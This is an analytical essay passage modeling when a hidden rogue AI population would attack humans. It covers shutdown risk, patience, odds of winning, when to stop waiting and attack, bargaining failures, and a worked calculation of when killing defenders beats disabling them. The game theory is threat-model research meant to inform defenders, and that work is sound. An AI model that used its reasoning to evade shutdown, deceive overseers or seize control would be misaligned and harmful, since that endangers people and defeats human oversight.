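In Saklakov's main example, the AI has a patience of 0.99 and the shutdown risk is 1% per step. If the reward per step, r, is 1, staying peaceful is worth 50.25 and attacking is worth 99 − C, where C is the AI's loss from attacking. The AI should therefore attack if C is less than 48.75 steps of reward. For an AI with a patience of 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10%, the threshold is only about 3.74 steps. It is lower despite the greater danger because this AI cares much less about the future that an attack would secure.

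The meaning of these numbers depends heavily on how long a step is. If a step is a year, an AI with a patience of 0.99 plans generations ahead. If a step is a day, the same AI cares less than 3% as much about a reward a year from now as about one today. A 1% shutdown risk per step would then give it only about a 3% chance of surviving the year.

To keep the analysis simple, Saklakov assumes that an attack always succeeds. This removes relative power from the decision, so an AI running on one rented computer would have the same reason to attack as one running on a million. The model can therefore show why a population certain to win might attack, but not how strong a population would need to be before attacking.

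The following arithmetic, which is not in Saklakov's paper, adds a chance of success. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the defenders destroy the population, which then earns no further reward. Attacking reduces the population's total reward by C whether or not it succeeds, so an attack is worth −C + pγr/(1 − γ). With a patience γ of 0.99, a reward r of 1 per step and C equal to 1, the population should attack if p is greater than (1 + V)/99, where V is the value of staying peaceful.

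| Shutdown risk per step | Value of staying peaceful | Attack threshold | Threshold if winning also doubles the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 52% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 93% | 46% |
| 0 | 100 | never attacks | 51% |

Attacking is worth more than hiding when the population's chance of winning is above the attack threshold, which is roughly the fraction of a safe future's value that it can get by hiding. With a shutdown risk of 1%, hiding gives the population about half of that value, so it needs about an even chance of winning for an attack to be worthwhile. With a risk of 0.1%, hiding gives it most of that value, so an attack is worthwhile only if it is almost certain to win.

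In the third column, a population that faces no shutdown risk never attacks, even if it is sure to win, because victory in Saklakov's model brings only safety. The last column adds back the motive from the lottery by assuming that a victorious population earns twice as much per step, which halves every threshold. A population with both motives may therefore attack at odds that neither motive would justify alone.

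Victory might also bring less safety than Saklakov assumes. A population that defeated the human defenders could still lose its machines to accidents, shortages of parts or rival AIs. If winning reduced the risk of destruction per step from 1% to 0.1% rather than to zero, and brought no extra reward, the threshold would rise from 52% to 57%.

Greater patience, by contrast, lowers the threshold. With a shutdown risk of 1% and a cost of 1, raising the population's patience from 0.99 to 0.999 would cut its threshold from 52% to about 9%. A population that cares about the next thousand steps can expect to lose nearly all of them if it hides at that risk. But the most patient populations also have the most to gain by waiting for better odds, if they expect their strength to grow.

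Saklakov then models how humans would respond, using a game in which they either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If both sides know that the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans do best to try to shut it down first, and the AI, expecting this, has no reason to cooperate. Peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting and humans know it.

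The defenders have usually made this choice already for a rogue population, since they would shut it down whatever it intended. But they still have to decide how hard to search. Searching harder raises the population's risk of shutdown, which gives it more reason to attack, and can also lower its chance of winning, which gives it less. Suppose a population has a 30% chance of winning and faces a shutdown risk of 1%. It would need a chance of winning above 52% for attacking to be worth more than hiding, so it hides. The defenders then increase the risk to 10%, which lowers that threshold to 10%. If the extra searching also reduces the population's chance of winning to 5%, it still does better to hide. If the chance falls only to 20%, the population now has reason to attack, although it is weaker than before.

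Defenders should still search for rogue populations, because a more intensive search may destroy one before it can do anything. But they should probably make a population easier to beat before they make it easier to find, or at the same time. The worst combination would be a search that finds a few computers each week but leaves the rest able to do serious damage.

### Whether real agents resemble the models

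Each of these models assumes an agent with a certain kind of goal and derives what that agent should do. Some researchers have tried to prove that most possible agents would have reason to seek power or avoid shutdown. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading proofs establish much less.

One of his targets is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left or right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, but shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. If you shuffle any set of rewards among the states, more arrangements will make a room the best choice than will make shutdown the best choice. In this sense, staying switched on is the best choice for most goals.

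In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has more states than either room, so by the same counting argument most agents would go there. A sophisticated agent might see that these states are all much the same and stay out, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. If it does go to Dreamland, engineers can easily keep it harmless.

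Thorstad also objects that developers don't assign goals at random. Most ways of treating an old lady in the street are bad, but that is no evidence that a reasonably decent person will mug her. He also argues that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

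These objections seriously weaken one of Saklakov's claims. Drawing on Turner's theorem, he states that an AI with no built-in aversion to harming people will almost always have a positive incentive to take control. His own examples contradict this. An AI with a patience of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1% is worse off attacking if the penalty for doing so is 50 steps of reward. An AI with a patience of 0.5 is worse off attacking even with no penalty and a 50% chance of being shut down at every step. Saklakov calls the second AI roughly indifferent, but by his formula, attacking would reduce its expected reward by a quarter.

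The objections weaken the argument about relative power less, because it needs only a population whose aims favour survival and resources. Thorstad's point about developers is also weaker once a population has been copying itself for years without a developer. But he is right that usefulness isn't enough. An agent that commits fraud to pay for its computers may still refuse to kill, as many human criminals would, and that refusal would raise the threshold at which it attacks or mean that it never attacks.

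Agents may also be too short-sighted for an attack to make sense. If attacking involves no loss and is certain to succeed, Saklakov's formula gives a minimum patience of 1/(1 + √h), where h is the shutdown risk per step in hiding. This is about 0.91 when h is 1% and about 0.97 when h is 0.1%, so the safer an agent is in hiding, the more it has to care about the distant future before an attack is worthwhile. The minimum is higher if attacking involves a loss or might fail.

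Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about an unlimited future, and many jobs people want done take hours or days. Others, such as helping a company grow for five years, would need a longer time horizon. Short-sighted agents are only partly reassuring, because they would not hide patiently and might do a great deal of damage for a small immediate gain.

Some populations might be easily satisfied. Suppose a population wants only enough computing power to run a million copies and already has it. In the lottery model, it has no reason to attack, whatever its chance of winning. In Saklakov's model, it may still attack to avoid being shut down and losing what it has. That motive goes away only if the risk of shutdown is low, which requires people who discover the population to be willing to leave it running. They might be unable to tell that its aims are modest.

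### Misjudging the odds

A population decides whether to attack based on its estimated chance of winning, which may be wrong. If it has 5% of the resources and a war would destroy a fifth of them, its threshold for attacking is a 6.25% chance of winning. Suppose its true chance is 3% but it estimates 10%. It will attack, expecting to end up with 8% of the original resources on average. The true average is 2.4%, less than half of what it could have kept by hiding. The opposite mistake would keep it in hiding when attacking would gain it more on average. A population with a low threshold has to tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance, which is hard even for professional forecasters.

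Goldstein argues that the odds of a war between AI and humanity would be unusually hard to estimate. No such war has ever happened, whereas states can judge their chances against each other from past wars and the armies each side has. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of military victory. Much of the fighting might take place over computer networks, where there is little precedent. The two sides would also have very different weaknesses, since a chemical weapon that kills people may not damage a server. AIs might also make decisions in a fraction of a second that would take a committee of generals all day.

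AIs and humans could also make different mistakes. Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident, because they don't believe an AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. If they are sure they would win, they will see little need to prepare.

In the lottery model, disagreement about the odds can cause a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Suppose both think A has an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) and war would destroy a fifth of the pot (d = 0.2). Each then expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives A between 40% and 60%. (Goldstein's formula for the upper end of this range contains a slip and should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).) The range shrinks if each side is optimistic about its own chances. It disappears when A's estimate of p exceeds B's estimate of p by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points here.

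States often avoid war by agreeing on a division within this range, but a hidden population can't do so without revealing itself. It also can't show the defenders how strong it is while it stays hidden, so they are likely to underestimate it.

Defenders can make a rogue AI population less likely to win by keeping backup systems and emergency plans secret, but secret defences don't deter an attack because they don't change the population's estimate of its chances. To deter an attack, the defenders have to let the population learn enough about their defences to see that it would probably lose, and what it learns may also help it find a way around them.

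## How growth and decline affect the timing of an attack

Unlike a population of fixed strength, a population that is growing stronger can improve its chance of winning by attacking later. If it expects that chance to rise from 10% to 60% within two years, attacking today would give up most of its chance of winning. But the plan to wait is worth nothing if the defenders find the population during those two years.

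Governments that stockpile cyberweapons face a similar problem. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when to use resources such as zero-day exploits, which break into software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. Using an exploit may well prevent its owner from using it again, which is a reason to save it until the stakes are high. But if the owner waits too long, somebody may find and fix the flaw. In ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula*, Iliev concluded that the less persistent the resource, the sooner its owner should use it. A rogue population differs in that it waits for better odds rather than higher stakes, and it risks its own survival as well as its weapon.

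### A rule for waiting

Simple calculus gives a rule for when such a population should stop waiting and attack. The rule is illustrative and does not come from a published model.

Suppose the population's chance of winning, p, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, growing exponentially while small and leveling off as it approaches 100%. Then p grows at a rate of kp(1 − p) per month, where k is the early growth rate. If p at first doubles every four months, k is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17.

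Suppose also that hiding yields little in itself and that a failed attack is worth nothing. Each month of delay reduces the value of a later victory by a fraction h, which is the shutdown risk plus the population's impatience. The value of planning to attack after t months is then proportional to

e^(−ht) × p(t).

Waiting raises p by a fraction k(1 − p) per month and costs a fraction h per month. The population should therefore wait as long as k(1 − p) is greater than h. The best moment to attack comes when they are equal, which is when

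p = 1 − h/k.

If h is 5% per month, the population should attack when its chance of winning reaches about 71%. If h is 1%, it should wait until that chance reaches about 94%. If h is at least as large as k, waiting never helps, so a population that is going to attack at all should do it at once.

The following table is for a population that starts with a 1% chance of winning and is not impatient, so h comes entirely from the risk of shutdown.

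| Shutdown risk per month | Chance of winning when it attacks | Months it waits | Chance it survives the wait | Chance it survives and wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 43 | 65% | 62% |
| 5% | 71% | 32 | 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 42% | 25 | 8% | 4% |
| 15% | 13% | 16 | 9% | 1.3% |
| 18% or more | 1% | 0 | 100% | 1% |

A rogue AI population with good hiding places attacks late, when it will probably succeed. Effective searching destroys most populations before they attack and leads the rest to attack early, when they will probably fail. This reduces the chance that the population eventually wins from 62% to 1%.

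As defenders search harder, the chance that the rogue population attacks at all falls to less than one in ten and then jumps to 100%, because a population that expects to be found very soon has no reason to wait. A search that intense would replace a small chance of a serious attack with an attack that is certain to happen but nearly always fails. Whether this is better depends on how many people a failed attack would kill.

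The defenders can avoid this trade-off by searching quietly, because the population times its attack according to the risk it believes it faces. If it believes the risk is 1% per month when the actual risk is 18%, it will plan to wait 43 months but have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving that long.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that hiding yields little, which may be wrong for a population that earns a decent living. Suppose h is 5% and each month in hiding is worth 1% as much as victory. The population should then wait until its chance of winning is about 79% instead of 71%. If each month is worth 5% as much as victory, the population always does better by hiding than by attacking.

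The assumption that p will eventually approach 100% is more doubtful. Some populations may never have more than a 20% chance of winning, however long they wait. If the curve levels off at a ceiling M, the best time to attack is when p = M(1 − h/k), so a population with a ceiling of 20% and an h of 5% should attack at about 14%. A population with a low chance of winning is therefore not necessarily still waiting, because it may already be about as strong as it will ever be.

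The shutdown risk might also rise as the population grows, which would bring the attack forward. The population would probably have only rough guesses at k, h and p.

The most serious omission is the effect of the population's opponents on the curve. The defenders can anticipate an attack and act first, and their own AI may improve faster than the population does.

### Why a rising population could not promise restraint

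If the population's chance of winning is rising, the defenders' chance is falling, and they have a reason to fight before it falls further. Declining states face the same problem. Levy argues in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that the strength of a declining state's motive depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how it rates its chance of winning now with acceptable losses.

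An obvious solution would be for the rising side to promise not to exploit its future strength. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why such a promise would be worth little. He extends the costly lottery over many periods. In each period the rising side, A, demands a share of the pot, and the declining side, B, either accepts or starts a war that settles the matter for good. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and p₂ from then on. Once A is stronger, it will demand so much that B only just prefers accepting to fighting. The best A can do to buy B's patience is to demand nothing in the first period. Even so, B does better to attack at once if

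δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where δ is how much each side values the next period compared with this one, and c is what a war would cost B.

For example, suppose a rogue population has a 10% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 60% chance from next year. Let one unit be the value of controlling everything in dispute for a year. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, controlling it forever is worth 10 units. If a war would do 2 units of damage to the defenders, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 units to them. If they keep the peace, they control everything for one year, but then the population can demand 80% of it, because fighting then would be worth only 2 units to the defenders. Peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units, and they should fight now. If the population's chance were going to rise only to 12%, peace would be worth 7.12 units and they should not attack.

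The defenders in this example fight because they would dislike the peace they would have to accept later. They don't have to expect an attack, and neither side is mistaken about the odds or about what the other wants.

Fearon suggests that one way for the rising side to avert a preventive attack is to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. States in the old European balance of power sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain territory in compensation. This would be much harder for a rogue AI population. It could promise to stop at a thousand copies, but the defenders couldn't count the copies, and it could make more from one set of weights on a hidden drive.

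Better information might not prevent a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it realized that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Defenders who learned exactly what a rogue AI population wanted might reach the same conclusion.

Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require any change in strength. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight if it expects war to cost less than guarding against the enemy forever. If monitoring a known population costs 2 units a year and δ is 0.9, the total discounted cost is 20 units, so defenders might accept a dangerous operation that costs 15 units to eliminate it.

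### Who has the stronger reason to strike first

Goldstein applies this theory to AI. He expects AIs to gain power relative to humanity because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own improvement. Sudden gains worry him most because they leave the declining side little time to find allies, strengthen itself or reach an agreement. Some of the most natural agreements would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, so bargaining over the switch is as hard as bargaining over territory that would give its owner a military advantage.

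The theory of shifting power implies that while a rogue population's relative power is rising, it has reason to wait and humans have the stronger reason to strike first. For example, if a population has a 10% chance of winning and a 5% monthly risk of being shut down (h), waiting raises its chance of winning by almost 16% of its current value per month. Even after allowing for the shutdown risk, the value of its plan grows by more than 10% a month, and each month of delay leaves the defenders worse off.

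The historical record gives only moderate support to the idea that declining powers attack for this reason. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that shifts in power had only sometimes led to war, and it identified no democracy that had started a preventive war. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

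Shutting down a rogue population would also be easier to justify than invading a country. It would be more like Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Goldstein cites as a preventive attack. Israel, a democracy, used a single raid to stop a shift in power without starting a full war. Seizing servers would be milder still, so the reluctance of democracies to start preventive wars probably wouldn't hold defenders back for long.

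A rising population may expect the defenders to attack and strike first. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) call a war preemptive if one side starts it to forestall an immediate attack, and preventive if the aim is to stop a long-term shift in power. A rising population can have only the preemptive motive, since the shift in power favors it. In terms of the waiting rule, news of an imminent raid raises h above k.

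Surprise makes preemption more tempting. Fearon shows that no peace can hold if striking first instead of second raises one side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is at stake. If a rogue population would have a 30% chance of winning by surprise attack and a 5% chance after being raided, peace is impossible whenever the combined costs are below 25% of the stakes. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large between states, which usually know where each other's armies are. The advantages could easily be larger for a hidden population, though one that can move its copies elsewhere has a safer response to a raid than war.

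### Whether a rogue population would be rising

Goldstein's reasons for expecting AIs to gain power apply to AI in general, including the AI that works for the defenders. A rogue population would probably have agents less capable than the best current models and lack the computing power to train such models itself. It would get better models mainly by stealing them or downloading open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. Its prospects therefore depend on how fast the best models improve and how far behind them the open-weight models are.

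The most capable AI models are improving quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 the following April. Models are also improving quickly at hacking. According to a Lyptus Research study reported in The Decoder, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and was about three hours by early 2026.

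Open-weight models are several months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. Estimates for hacking are somewhat longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is 6 to 7 months.

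These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be training on the public questions, deliberately or not. Some of the difference could also arise because researchers often run private tests through outside companies, which may run the open models badly. The analysis also found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, whereas AISI found that it had shrunk for hacking.

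All these estimates are backward-looking. A four-month lag means that today's best open-weight models match the frontier of four months ago. A population deciding whether to wait needs to know when open-weight models will match today's frontier, which these estimates don't measure. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

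Meanwhile, the same level of ability is getting cheaper. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later with similar ability on these tasks, cost $0.28. In another pair, the cost fell less, from $15.17 to $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, and a population's costs would be different if it ran its own copies. But if its costs fell by as much as in the first pair, it could attempt about 45 times as many tasks for the same money, even if its agents didn't improve.

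### Keeping pace

A population that always switches to the best open-weight model stays a roughly constant number of months behind the frontier. If Lyptus Research's figures are right, open-weight models are 5.7 months behind in hacking, and the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles in the same time. The population's agents could then always complete tasks about half as long as the defenders' best agents could. They would improve enormously, but not relative to the defenders.

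Agents that replace themselves with a new model from another developer to stay competitive might hand everything they own to a system with different goals. Agents that care about their own goals may therefore prefer to stay as they are and fall behind.

The lag helps defenders only if they use it. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But many defenders are slow, and better AI at the frontier doesn't protect users who haven't yet received a security fix. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before users received them. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

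Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself during the July attack. But a critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A population that only keeps pace with the security teams that could shut it down might therefore still gain power relative to hospitals.

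If a rogue AI population's chance of defeating the teams opposing it stays level, it gains nothing by waiting and must choose between attacking now and staying hidden. A population with a steady 5% chance will usually do better to hide. If cheaper computing lets the population multiply faster than its opponents can, its chance may still rise for a while. The waiting rule then applies, but the chance can only rise to a low maximum.

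### Falling behind

A population that can't change models soon loses its technical advantage. Suppose one formed from stolen copies of GPT-5 in August 2025. By the following April, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, though well within the margin of error, and the best closed model was 9 points ahead. Levy notes that a state that is growing stronger in absolute terms may still have a preventive motive to attack if its rival is growing faster. The same would apply to this population, even if it had multiplied many times.

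Falling behind removes the reason to wait but doesn't by itself make an attack worthwhile. Suppose the population has an 8% chance of winning today and will have a 4% chance in six months. If a life in hiding is worth 5% as much as victory, the population should attack now, because an attack in six months will no longer be worthwhile. If hiding is worth 10% as much, it should not attack at either time. Hiding would also become more dangerous as defenders improve, so its value may fall.

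According to Levy's theory, weak states rarely act on preventive motives because they are unlikely to win even now. Most rogue populations that are falling behind would have the same problem. A population that starts with a stolen frontier model is a worrying exception. Its chance of winning may rise for some months as it multiplies, then fall as the defenders' models improve. It would have the most reason to attack shortly before the peak, when the remaining gain from waiting no longer outweighs the risk of being shut down. The months after a theft would therefore be more dangerous than the years that follow.

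A population with no realistic chance of winning could keep its frauds small and its copies few, so that the defenders would lose more by hunting down the last copies than by tolerating them. Powell's comparison favours peace in this case. The population would still do some harm, but it would have a reason to limit it.

A declining population could also give up and offer to cooperate in return for a modest amount of computing power. But the defenders are now the rising side and, like a growing population, they can't credibly promise restraint. Baliga and Sjöström describe rebels who refuse a share of a country's resources from a weak government because they expect it to break the agreement once it is stronger. A population would have similar doubts about an offer to leave a few of its copies running. The defenders would have doubts too, since computing power given to the population could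 make it dangerous again. Between governments and rebels, small payments in return for short periods of good behaviour can sometimes solve this problem if each payment changes the balance of power only slightly.

Each side might believe it is falling behind. Levy suggests that this can happen when two states measure power differently, and gives Japan and the United States before Pearl Harbor as a possible example. Defenders might count rogue agents and see a threat that doubles every few months, while the agents might compare themselves with the newest closed models and see their chances shrinking. Each side would then have a reason to attack early, though at most one of them could be right about falling behind.

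## Whether removing human defenders would require killing people

A rogue AI population could stop human defenders without killing any of them. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot needs to keep its roboticist from unplugging it, and it would be as safe if he lost his laboratory key as if he died. Similarly, a rogue AI population has a reason to take away the defenders' ability to find it and shut it down. It has a reason to kill them only if killing does this better than its other options, by enough to outweigh any disadvantages of killing.

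According to Premise 4, removing the defenders becomes more worthwhile as relative power grows, but the incentive to kill them may rise at first and then fall. A population only just strong enough to win might have to kill people to be sure of winning, whereas a vastly stronger one could make them harmless without hurting anyone.

### The population's options

Besides killing the defenders, a rogue AI population can evade, deceive, bargain with or disable them. Disabling them means leaving them unhurt but unable to act against it. The population could also kill people in general, not only defenders. The table compares these options at three levels of relative power: low, where the population would almost certainly lose an open conflict; contested, where either side might win; and overwhelming, where the population would almost certainly win.

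| Option | Low power | Contested power | Overwhelming power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the defenders | Gains survival and time; slows growth | Keeps the chance of a better moment; gets harder as the population grows | Gains nothing, since no one can shut it down |
| Deceive them | Delays a search cheaply; exposure could start one | Slows and divides them; more people are checking | Gains little |
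| Bargain with them | Reveals a population that has little to offer | Saves both sides the losses of war; neither can trust the other | Gains whatever trade is worth, which may be little |
| Disable them | Gains a short respite; starts a hunt | Could end the shutdown risk; they may recover | Makes the population safe at almost no cost |
| Kill them | Gains little more than disabling; starts a larger hunt | Makes recovery slower; hardens resistance | Adds almost nothing to disabling |
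| Kill people at large | Almost certainly leads to its destruction | Might stop new defenders from appearing; turns everyone against it and ends its income | Adds a tiny amount of safety and resources |

A weak population gains very little from any attack. Defenders who lose their computers for a day will get them back, and colleagues will replace any defenders who die. Killing defenders is worse for the population than disabling their computers, because it brings in people who were not searching before. A government might leave a fraud to the police, but it would send its intelligence services after whoever murdered its officials. Evasion and deception are much less risky, and they leave the population free to try something else later.

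While power is contested, disabling the defenders might end the danger of shutdown, but they could recover. People who have lost their equipment still know how to rebuild it, so the AI population would have to keep them helpless for as long as it wanted to stay safe. Killing them would also remove that knowledge. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that both people and AIs would have good reason to make any attack permanent, since an opponent who regroups can launch a devastating counterattack. However, they count any attack that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals as successful, so a successful attack could leave people alive but powerless.

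Killing also has drawbacks that disabling does not. Survivors who expect to be killed anyway have no reason to surrender, and bystanders who might have stayed out of the conflict would join it. The AI population would lose its customers, and perhaps workers it still needs. These drawbacks are much greater if it kills the general public, most of whom were never able to shut it down. The main strategic reason to do so would be that almost anyone could become a defender with enough time and training.

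A population that wanted to disable the defenders without killing anyone might still end up in a war that killed a great many people. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too. In his figures, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. By these figures, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

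States manage this with the help of focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Focal points work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI population may have no civilians or cities of its own, so people could not offer equivalent restraint in return for the AIs sparing human civilians and cities. The AIs' computers may also be in data centres inside human cities, where an attack by the defenders could kill bystanders.

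### When taking pays better than trading

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument about gathering resources into a mathematical model. Researchers can also use it to ask when an agent would trade with people or leave them alone.

The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or technology, and some produce more of them. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the possible plan with the highest total value.

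Suppose people live in a region where nothing that happens directly affects the agent's total utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can get resources from that region by a plan that returns at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources would allow a higher total utility than it could achieve without any from the region, then every optimal plan draws resources from the region.

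This remains true if the agent cares slightly about region h. If changes in h can matter to the agent by at most Δ, it still uses the region's resources whenever they would let it achieve a total above u + Δ elsewhere. For example, if leaving the region untouched is worth 5 to the agent and the region's resources would add 8 elsewhere, the agent uses them.

In the worked example, each region is a row of bits set to 0 or 1, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy and use that unit to change a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. If it is indifferent to region h and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in h, or all but one. If it cares about h, it sets many of the bits there to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. In both cases, people who liked the original pattern in h would lose it.

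The proof shows that the agent wouldn't ignore a region with useful resources, but not that it would kill anyone. Buying electricity from people draws resources from their region, just as seizing a power station does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants. They think it is reasonable to expect trade if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

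Relative power matters because taking things by force may fail. Suppose trade with people is worth 10 to a population and everything they own is worth 30, but the population would lose 6 by fighting, whether or not it won. If a failed attack brings in nothing and ends the trade, an attack with a chance of success p is worth 30p − 6 on average. Attacking is therefore better than trading only if p is above about 53%. If trade were worth 20, p would have to be above about 87%.

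The formal model has no such p, because the agent always finds the best plan and has no opponents who plan against it. People in region h can't reach into another region to switch the agent off. The theorems are therefore most relevant to a population so strong that defenders no longer threaten it, and they imply that such a population has a reason to take what people have.

### Whether peace would pay

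Barnett doubted that takeover would be worthwhile even for an AI that found it easy, and expects AIs to benefit from compromise over a long middle range of power. If AIs become stronger gradually, there may be many years in which they are powerful but still have to coexist with people and other AIs that could seriously harm them. During that time, they would usually gain more by working within a shared system of laws than by fighting.

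He thinks this need not change as AIs grow stronger, because people who are easy to defeat also pose little threat. A billionaire has far more power than a minimum-wage worker but would gain nothing worthwhile by robbing one. AIs that seized people's property might also weaken the rules that stop other AIs from seizing theirs. Critics reply that AIs could obey the law only until they can safely break it, and then agree to respect one another's property but not people's.

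Barnett's argument applies much better to an AI with a legal income than to a rogue population. Human defenders could still delete the population throughout the middle range of power, whereas the worker in Barnett's analogy can't delete the billionaire. The population also has no legal property to protect, and the more it steals instead of earning, the less it would lose by ending trade with people.

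Salib and Goldstein ask whether people could give AIs a lawful position worth protecting. Under current law, an AI is property, and its owner can delete it. In their model, people and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would create the same prisoner's dilemma.

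Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because people already intend to delete it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that benefit both, and an AI that attacked would lose all future trades.

With their numbers, leaving a peaceful opponent alone would be better than attacking it only if trade added more than 2,000 to the value of peace. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack, so each side would need some confidence that the other would not.

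A hidden population has no agreement with humans, so attacking would expose it but would not forfeit any rights. The defenders could try to change this by publicly offering agents that came forward a limited right to run and earn money under supervision. The offer might appeal to agents with modest aims. But agents still inside laboratories would also learn that escaping could win them legal rights, and the defenders might reasonably decide that this was too dangerous.

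Salib and Goldstein propose these rights for AIs of moderate power, which could do great harm but would risk a lot in an all-out conflict. An AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people, although Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay useful to AIs for longer than most people expect.

### Why a stronger population might kill fewer people

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people in taking over, because they would find it harder to get a very high chance of success without killing. Even after winning, they might not have complete control, and killing most of the survivors could help them keep power. However, Greenblatt also notes that killing fewer people might help AIs keep human allies for a while.

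A calculation, which is not Greenblatt's, shows how the incentive to kill could rise and then fall. Let x be the population's chance of winning if it only disables the defenders, and suppose that killing them raises this chance by 0.5x(1 − x). The increase is small when x is near 0, because a population too weak to disable its opponents can't kill many of them either. It is also small when x is near 1, because the population would almost certainly win anyway. Suppose too that killing has drawbacks equal to 5% of the value of victory, and that hiding is worth 30% of that value.

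If x, the population's chance of winning by disabling the defenders, is 10%, disabling them is worth 10% of victory and killing them 9.5%. Both are worth less than hiding, so the population hides. If x is 50%, disabling is worth 50% and killing 57.5%, so it kills them. If x is 95%, killing would raise its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, which is less than the 5% penalty for killing, so it disables them instead. On these assumptions, the population hides when x is below about 26%, kills between 26% and 89%, and disables above 89%.

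The fall at the end occurs only if killing has some downside for the population. If that downside were greater than 12.5% of the value of victory, the population would never kill, since killing never raises its chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the downside were 1% of the value of victory, the population would prefer killing until x reached about 98%. If there were no downside, no amount of extra strength would make the population stop. Anything that makes the population less willing to kill, such as a dislike of harming people that remains from its training, therefore matters most when the population is very strong or only just strong enough to attack.

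Greenblatt's own estimates cover all deaths caused by a takeover, including those after the AIs have won. He guesses that if misaligned AIs, whose behaviour seriously violates their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power, about 50% of people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, and he doesn't think moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what people do.

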